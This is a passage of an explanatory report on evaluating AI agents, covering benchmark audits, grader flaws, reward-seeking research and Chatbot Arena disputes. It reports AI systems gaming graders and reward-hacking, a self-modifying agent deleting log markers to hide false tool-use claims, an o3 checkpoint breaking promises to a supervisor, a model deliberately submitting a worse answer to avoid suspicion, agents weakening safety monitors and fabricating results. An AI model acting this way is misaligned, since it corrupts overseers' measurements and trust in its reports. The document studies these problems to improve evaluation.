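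That 5% is probably one conversation, and a fall from four failures to one could easily be chance. The second run also repeated the test that had suggested the fix, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of change. Chance can also mislead teams when they test a fix on a single failure from real use. If an agent solves a task 75% of the time, the attempt after a failure will succeed three times out of four even if nothing has been fixed. Teams therefore need to run each new task several times both before and after the fix.

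More seriously, a team can only write tests for failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected", with a bias towards severe problems. Suppose a hypothetical agent fails 1,000 times a month, with 500 crashes and 500 plausible wrong answers. Customers report one in five of the crashes and one in a hundred of the wrong answers, so the team receives 100 reports of crashes and five of wrong answers. If the team turns every report into a test and then fixes every crash, the agent's pass rate on those tests will rise from 0 to 95%, but the 500 wrong answers a month will continue.

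Teams can reduce this bias by checking a sample of all conversations, whether or not anyone complained. Anthropic recommends reading some every week, and Google's tool can use model judges to grade live traffic continuously. A judge's average score may still hide a failure. One simulated customer asked for dorm rooms at a particular hostel, and the planner repeated its earlier hotel results. Google's standard judge detected this but gave the conversation 0.80 because the planner had met four of the judge's five criteria. To catch such failures, the coding agent had already written a separate rubric that checked only whether the planner followed the customer's changed request.

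### Training and testing in the same kind of environment

Harbor runs agents for training as well as for testing. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) explains that agent developers kept asking for a way to improve their agents in the environments they used to evaluate them. Both training and testing use the number the verifier writes after each rollout. An evaluator averages these numbers, while a developer doing reinforcement learning uses each one as a reward, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a score of 1. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the successful rollouts and trains a model to imitate them.

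Using the same environments for testing, training and deployment saves developers from building everything twice, and lets a model practise with the tools it will use at work. Training on the test tasks would be contamination, but scores can be distorted even when the training tasks are different. A model may learn the patterns of one style of task and verifier, such as where the tests usually are and which cases they tend to leave out. Its scores on benchmarks in that style will then rise more than its performance on other work.

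Mistakes in a verifier also do more damage in training than in testing. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in Tau2-Bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The model loses one point if this happens in a test, but if the same score were used as a training reward, it would teach the model to stop looking for such solutions.

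The opposite mistake, rewarding bad work, is common enough to measure. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines SWE-smith, a public training set of coding tasks made by inserting bugs into real projects. Its makers had released 5,016 rollouts that passed their tests and used them to train a model that scores 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Rajan selected 873 of these rollouts whose patches differed from the reference repair and ran each patch and the reference on the same inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the results differed on an input that the bug report described.

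Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of items in a list. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong, and a second model judged more of them wrong. The two agreed that 6.4% were wrong, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one. No person checked these labels. The share of wrong patches in the whole training set is probably a little lower, because Rajan had already set aside the patches that matched the reference. In a second public set, R2E-Gym, the first reviewer judged 5.4% wrong.

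Some of the patches were plainly written to pass the tests. One skipped the exact path the test checked. Another detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. The amount of harm such examples do is less clear. Rajan makes no claim about this, and cites an experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed the results on held-out problems by only 0.20 points.

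SWE-smith and R2E-Gym both follow SWE-bench's pattern. Companies publish much less about their own training environments, so outsiders can't easily tell how closely those resemble the benchmarks. Merrill and Shaw say several AI labs and data vendors called the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 some of the best environments they had seen. This suggests that people who buy and sell training environments study benchmark tasks closely, but it doesn't show that they copy them.

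### Whether training makes models aim at the grader

Reward-seeking, or aiming for whatever the grader rewards, is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the Apollo Research and OpenAI experiments mentioned earlier, in which researchers told the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders.

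The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote programs from prompts that mentioned neither preference. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of programs in which each copy used mostly double quotation marks, the measure is

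logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)).

A positive result means the model sided with the grader. The logit keeps the measure from flattening when shares are close to 0 or 1. The documents had to describe two opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one, models assumed everybody else shared it. A model might then have followed the grader's preference to please the user.

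Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target every time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to incomplete training, since the original model already tended to favour the grader.

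They then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. All four came from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or an invented European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

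A further experiment tested honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. When the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

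The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not make the model less honest. But it became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed the same pattern.

These results come from one training run, and the released o3 also had safety training. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the change. The size of the effect probably varies between models. Training to reward-hack greatly increased gpt-oss-120b's shift towards the grader, but increased Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15 percentage points.

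The study adds support for the earlier worry that a model could score well wherever it can guess the grader's criteria, though the study did not measure benchmark scores.

### Agents that change their own code

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues automated most of the loop. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favoring high scorers with few descendants. The system uses that agent's records of failed tasks to change the agent's scaffold, then tests the new version on a coding benchmark. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model stays the same.

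After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on a selection of SWE-bench tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. Choosing the best of many variants inflates a score, but this can explain only part of the SWE-bench gain. With 80 equally able agents, 200 tasks and independent errors, luck would raise the best score by roughly 7 to 9 points. The scaffold also improved results with other language models, which is evidence that its benefits aren't limited to one model, but it could still be suited to SWE-bench in particular.

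The system also gamed a score. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. They checked for false claims using markers that the software wrote to a log whenever an agent used a tool. Because the agent could edit part of this check, one descendant removed the markers from the log, which disabled the detection of false claims and gave it a perfect score. Selection by score favoured this version.

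A 2026 successor, Hyperagents, extends the method by letting the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, as well as the agent that does the tasks. It reports that some improvements to this procedure carried over from one domain to another. Such transfer is a better sign of general progress than a higher score on the original benchmark, but people still choose the domains and the scoring rules.

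Large companies run a slower version of the same loop, with people in charge. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff, in interviews, credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Here too, agents that can edit the software that monitors them can make its results meaningless. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident report from October, in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. The article does not indicate that anyone was selecting those agents by score.

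Other designs have the system generate new tasks instead of new code. *Rethinking Evaluation for Agents That Never Stop Learning*, by jbarnes850, proposes a loop with three parts. A "teacher" examines an agent's failures and decides what to test next. A "generator" makes new tasks by altering existing ones, for example by renaming files, rearranging folders or adding distractions, while keeping a program that can check the answer. The agent then attempts the new tasks without learning during the test.

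The proposal concentrates tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, where each result is most informative. It has no results yet. A generator might produce many versions of a few familiar problems, as happened with the agent that set itself calculators and palindrome checkers. Altering human-written tasks gives some protection against this, but the new tasks can cover only the same kinds of work as the originals.

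### People choose which tasks to hand over

Usage records can mislead even if nobody trains on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

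The tasks are real, which is a great advantage over a benchmark. But the researchers chose them, and their choices depend on what they expect agents to manage. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned its staff may have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not measure changes in capability alone.

The effect could be large. OpenAI reported that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. If agents did only these two kinds of task and never improved at either, their average success rate would be 25 + 54*m* per cent, where *m* is the fraction of tasks that are monitoring. Raising *m* from 0 to 0.39 would lift the average from 25% to 46%, almost exactly the rise that OpenAI reported.

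The real mix moved somewhat in this direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, classified the text that the company's coding agents produced. In January, most of it was for research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring. These figures count text rather than tasks and don't separate tasks by length, so they can't show how much of the rise came from the change in mix.

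Selection can also make agents' improvement look smaller. According to the September report, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Outside the company, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. People who trust an agent more may also give it harder work within each length band, which would hide some of its improvement. A doubling in seven months probably reflects better agents in part, but the figures don't show how much.

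The grading method adds more uncertainty. In the September analysis, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the excluded tasks were mostly failures, the success rates were too high. The analysis also counted tasks completed with human help as successes, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

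Anthropic uses a different measure, according to The Rundown AI. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate covers work that people kept for themselves as well as work they handed over, so choosing easy tasks for Claude raises the figure less. But it relies partly on ratings by Claude, so Claude is partly assessing itself.

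METR, which measures what AI systems can do, encountered the same selection problem in an experiment on programmers (METR, 2026). In its first study, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. A second study began that August with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

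METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some refused to participate. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

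Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time, but if the developer holds back those three tasks, the experiment will find no saving. The true benefit was therefore probably larger than METR measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data with assumptions that deliberately favour AI and estimates a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% overall in METR's results.

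People give agents the work that suits agents, which makes OpenAI's success rate too high as an estimate for research tasks in general. The same habit makes METR's estimate too low, because people keep that work out of an experiment in which they might have to do it without the agent.

### Safeguards

The basic protection is to keep training and test tasks in separate pools. When many tasks come from the same software project, dividing the pools by project is safer than splitting tasks at random, because a model that has trained on one bug in Django, a web framework, has learned something about Django's other code. If models can learn to satisfy verifiers in general, as the o3 results suggest, the test pool also needs different kinds of verifier from the training pool, written by different people.

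Hiding the tests does not always prevent cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. Evaluators who only check for suspiciously high scores may also miss cheating. In another case they cite, a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Keeping the answers on a machine the agent can't reach is a stronger defence than looking for odd results afterwards.

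When the test tasks have to change, fixed anchor tasks can link the old version to the new one. For example, agent A might score 60% on the old test and a newer agent, B, 50% on the new one. On the anchor tasks, which both attempted, A scored 50% and B scored 70%. In a simple item response model with equally hard tasks in each set, the logit of a score is the agent's ability minus the difficulty of the tasks. B's ability is therefore higher by logit(0.7) − logit(0.5), or about 0.85. Since B scored 50% on the new test, we would expect A to score about 30% there, so B is the better agent despite its lower published score.

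The link needs many anchor tasks. With only 20, each of those anchor scores would have a standard error of 10 or 11 points. The link also fails if the anchors leak, because an agent that has trained on them looks more able than it is and makes the new test look harder. Evaluators can watch for leaks by checking whether anchors become easier over time relative to other tasks of similar difficulty. As jbarnes850 points out, nobody yet knows how well the method works when the agent keeps learning.

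Fixed tasks would also help measure delegated work. A company could draw a random sample of its research tasks, including ones nobody would normally give to an agent, and run each new agent on them. A rise in the success rate on that sample couldn't come from a change in what people chose to delegate. METR is considering a similar experiment that would give all developers set tasks. This would be somewhat less realistic, because developers wouldn't be working on their own projects and priorities.

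Version numbers like Terminal-Bench's let readers see when a score's meaning has changed. One task in Terminal-Bench's first version involved downloading a YouTube video, but YouTube's bot defences change so often that a correct solution could fail the next day. Grading rules need versions too. Google's standard judges generate new criteria for every run, so Melnyk and Dai recommend tracking a specific fix with one stable measure and using the judges' scores only as a general sign of quality.

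Having tests written independently is the hardest safeguard to maintain, because the people and models that know an agent best can also write tests for it fastest. In Google's tool, whatever proposes a fix never grades it. Melnyk and Dai argue that an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the metric. The rule is sound but covers only grading. In the travel example, the coding agent that proposed the fix had also planned the scenarios and written the rubric, although a person approved the plan. A team that wants more independence could have someone else write a second set of conversations and withhold the results until the fix is final.

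Anthropic found that it works best to have a dedicated team maintain the core testing software while product teams and experts in each field write most of the tasks. It also suggests checking that two experts working separately would agree on whether an attempt passed. When models help write the tasks, running the code can catch many of their mistakes. Rajan asked models to write new tests that would block wrong patches, but 61.9% of these tests also rejected the reference solution. Rajan therefore kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's data. Developers can now add these tests before they train on those tasks again.

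## Audits of tasks, graders and leaderboards

The wrong patches that Rajan found in training data had all passed their tests. Graders also reject some correct work. Nobody can detect either kind of error from a benchmark score alone, so auditors have to read the tasks, the tests and the agents' logs. In 2025 and 2026, they did this for several of the best-known benchmarks and found many problems.

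### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were faulty. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

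The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the instruction never mentioned. One task asked for a change to Pylint, a program that checks Python code, and its tests required a new function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that solved the problem without a function of that name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. The tests for one task in SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a code change that had fixed three bugs, but the instruction described only one of them.

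The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. This selection favors tasks whose tests reject correct work, since those tests make models fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because the selection tends to miss tests that are too lenient, which a model would pass consistently.

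An agent that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% had little room left to improve by writing better code.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

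To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task. GPT-5 had the reference repair and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and for the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each of the three tested models reproduced the reference repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

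This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it gives examples rather than a count, so we can't tell how many points contamination added to their scores. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### SWE-Bench Pro

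SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, designed to be longer and more realistic than those in Verified. Frontier models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the results.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had Codex-based agents investigate each flagged task several times in its own environment, with a researcher making the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

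These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They could be too low, because the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks and the filter may have missed others. They could also be somewhat too high, because the engineers could read the pipeline's analysis after forming a first opinion.

The audit makes the 80.3% hard to interpret. The model solved 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but the agents considered this the main fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with some other main fault, such as an instruction that leaves out what the tests require. It may have guessed well or memorized the answers.

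OpenAI traces the recurring faults to the way builders collect these tasks. The bug reports and tests come from people who worked together and could ask each other questions. A programmer who writes tests for one particular repair has no reason to make sure they grade every other possible repair correctly. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, which is much more expensive than collecting them from old projects.

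### Telling hard tasks from broken ones

Builders who want a difficult benchmark face the same selection problem as OpenAI's auditors, because the tasks that every model fails include many that are impossible to pass. The Terminal-Bench team spent most of its effort on Harbor-Index separating the hard tasks from the impossible ones.

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
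| Three leading models succeeded in at most 6 of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
| A Gemini-3-Flash auditor accepted the task | 307 |
| Human reviewers selected the task | 100 |
| The task survived repeated audits and repairs | 82 |

The Gemini auditor could see each task's files, the 18 attempts and the grader's verdicts. It accepted a task only if every test followed from the instruction or the environment and the difficulty came from real work rather than from something such as an unstated number of decimal places. Fourteen reviewers then applied the same criteria, and a panel of three made the final choice.

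In this human round, reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken, even though the auditor had apparently accepted them. That rate doesn't apply to agent benchmarks in general, because these candidates, like OpenAI's 138, were chosen because models failed them. The drop from 307 to 100 doesn't measure broken tasks either, since the panel also wanted a balance of subjects. But the examples support OpenAI's findings on SWE-Bench Pro, because some Terminal-Bench tests also demanded exact labels and message formats that the instructions never specified.

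The team then repaired what it could. In SkillsBench, the grader had been comparing correct spreadsheets with out-of-date values. In GAIA2, a judge had failed agents for doing things in a different but harmless order. After each round of repairs, the team reran the models and used a judge model to check for correct work marked as failed and incorrect work marked as passed.

The judge reviewed all 1,414 rollouts behind the published results. It found that the agent had gamed the grader in nine (0.6%) and that faults in the grader or the infrastructure had caused wrong failures in 39. Terminal-Bench concludes that about 97% of the verdicts hold up. That figure is less impressive because agents succeeded so rarely that a grader that failed every attempt would have been right about 88% of the time. The nine gamed attempts also made up 6.3% of the 143 recorded passes, which is a more useful figure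 for leaderboard readers.

Terminal-Bench points out that the rate of gaming is low partly because several rounds of repairs had already fixed or removed tasks whose graders agents could game. The rate is therefore a poor guide to benchmarks that nobody has repaired.

### Shortcuts and leaks in HAL's logs

Kapoor and colleagues looked for shortcuts in 2,184 logs from four benchmarks that had not been through such repairs. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model, in this case GPT-5, reads logs and answers preset questions about them.

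In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent came across the official answer, either in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Agents did not always use the answers they found. GPT-4.1 found one in a summary of a paper and decided to continue with the task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also carried on without using one. Other agents guessed from common patterns instead of doing the required search, which could raise their scores.

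On CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to rerun the code behind a paper, o4-mini guessed some results from what it already knew. DeepSeek V3 edited a script to include made-up numbers after running into errors. When GPT-5 couldn't get the paper's code to work, it sometimes calculated results from the data by a different method. This last case is less clearly cheating, since a researcher might do the same and disclose it, but it doesn't reproduce the paper.

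The most expensive discovery was a leak in the official code for TAU-bench. The code included a scaffold that showed the model worked examples before each task, and some of those examples were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after spending about $1,000 on runs with the scaffold. They threw out the results because the leak would have inflated their published scores, even though no agent had gone looking for it.

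People checked samples of the model's flags and found them right in 87% of 49 cases on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on TAU-bench and all 31 on CORE-Bench. However, these flags were about whether agents had followed instructions or checked their work, not whether they had cheated. The checks also measured only precision, the share of flags that are right. To measure recall, the share of real cases that the model flags, people would have to read many long logs in which the model had found nothing. The eight leaked answers are therefore best read as a minimum.

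### Graders that can be gamed, and agents that game them

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in benchmarks without waiting for agents to find them. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, list its flaws and then get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The agent must start the benchmark in the normal way and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

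BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, it reached a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark. Their reach matters more than their number, because one benchmark-wide flaw can be enough to produce such a score. In the most common serious flaws, the agent and the grader shared an environment, or the grader relied on output the agent could have changed. Harbor addresses the first problem with an option to run the verifier in a separate container.

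Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones. After one round, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues argue that small repairs to the other benchmarks can't make up for a design that fails to separate the agent from its grader.

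A hackable share of zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack, so a stronger attacker might still succeed. It also doesn't show that the repaired graders accept honest work, which needs a separate check because most of the new tests that models wrote in Rajan's study rejected even the reference solution.

BenchJack shows what an agent could do if someone told it to cheat, not that the agents on a leaderboard did so. Evidence of that has to come from the logs of ranked runs, and there is some. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to a report on the project's GitHub page, it copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the reference repairs. Without them, its score would be about 61%. Wang and colleagues also cite METR, which saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hack in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

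The difference from the nine in 1,414 on Harbor-Index is large, but the models, tasks and definitions of gaming all differed, and Terminal-Bench had removed many opportunities for gaming. There is probably no typical rate. It makes sense for each leaderboard to publish its logs, as HAL does, so that outsiders can check the top entries.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard can be misleading even when nobody has tampered with the grades. The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a site where people write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It mainly tested chat rather than agents' work, but companies followed its rankings closely.

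Chatbot Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and beats model *j* with probability

π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

The published scores are on a logarithmic scale. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the decisive votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. The paper found that some companies tested many versions of a model under false names and then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers saw no private tests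 by academic laboratories. The conference abstract adds that the company with 27 versions made one model public, and it ranked second.

That model, a version of Llama 4, caused a separate argument because Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. LMArena, the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, said Meta should have made this clearer. It also promised to add the downloadable version of the model, in a statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

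### How much private testing helps

Publishing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, but LMArena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how much. The simulation by Singh and colleagues is not much help, because their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much the researchers had let the variants differ. LMArena's own simulation, with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, gave a gain of about 11 points.

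Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. A 17-point gap is ordinary noise for scores this imprecise, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best result. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

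LMArena also argued that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. It eventually does, but this can take a while if the old votes still count. An 11-point error after 3,000 votes would be nearly 7 points after another 2,000.

Private testing also lets a company find the variant that Arena's voters like best, an advantage that new votes can't remove. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this is no problem, because helping companies select the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is a fair defence of the chosen model's score but a less convincing one of the ranking, because a company that tests only one variant has no such choice. The discarded variants' scores also stay hidden. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply skipped over this, since those scores would help people judge how well companies were doing.

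### Unequal access to the data

Companies also get data from Chatbot Arena, including prompts that resemble those in future contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Companies get more prompts when they test more private variants and when their models appear in more contests. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Companies that serve their own models see every prompt sent to those models, while others could request only 20% of the data on theirs.

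LMArena disputed the figures, saying open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests rather than the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from those with only open weights. Their shares for the two groups, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Chatbot Arena data gives a model an advantage. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model, as judged by GPT-4o. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

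Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a model judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard itself. ArenaHard results normally agree closely with the leaderboard, but that agreement might weaken once developers train on similar prompts. MMLU is also too unlike chat to show whether the gain was specific to Chatbot Arena. The data may just be good training material for conversation in general, and chat prompts from elsewhere would have been a better test of that.

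Chatbot Arena's retirement of models caused another problem, because a retired model keeps the score it earned on old prompts while the prompts change. The share of non-English prompts, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model unusually good at Russian would rank too low if it had been retired early in that period. By the researchers' count, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the official list of retired models had only 47.

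### What the operators changed

LMArena adopted some of the recommendations quickly. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published in May, a score was labeled "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label remained until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena began giving less weight to frequent pairings in July. In September, it extended the label to every model that a company had tested anonymously before release.

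The site is now called Arena and has stricter rules about customised models. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies can offer a model on the site shortly before its general release. They must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and Arena removes the score if it differs.

But Arena has not adopted the recommendation that Singh and colleagues considered most important, to publish the score of every variant. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Arena also no longer promises in these rules to publish all the votes, and says only that it releases a fraction of its data. Readers can now see that a new score may be inflated, but they can't see how many variants the company tested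 before it.

### Models as auditors

Nearly all the audits of tasks and logs relied on language models, mainly because human review is slow. For an early study of why agents failed, six reviewers at Terminal-Bench labelled 200 rollouts twice, which took about 66 hours. They often disagreed. Different reviewers read different parts of the long logs, and about 30% of the tasks required expertise outside computer science just to understand the question. The team eventually gave up on fixed categories and had a judge model investigate each attempt in the task's container. The judge could rerun the grader and had to cite evidence for its claims.

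Agreement figures for such auditors need careful reading. Terminal-Bench compared its Gemini auditor with Claude Opus 4.7 on 74 tasks, and the two agreed in 89% of cases on whether to accept, reject or mark a task as unsure. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The reported value of 0.75 implies that the two would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance, so their agreement beyond chance was good. But both are models and may make the same mistakes. Gemini was the stricter of the two and rejected or marked as doubtful 1,004 of its 1,311 tasks. Human reviewers saw only the tasks it accepted. If it labelled some tasks broken because it couldn't follow a valid solution, Harbor-Index may have lost tasks that only a better model could solve.

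OpenAI compared its auditing agents with human engineers. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' choice of fault in 74% of cases, and the engineers found more broken tasks overall. The largest disagreement was about tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%. This gap is worrying because such tests give models credit for incomplete work. An auditor built on the same model as the tested agent may overlook the same requirements the agent missed.

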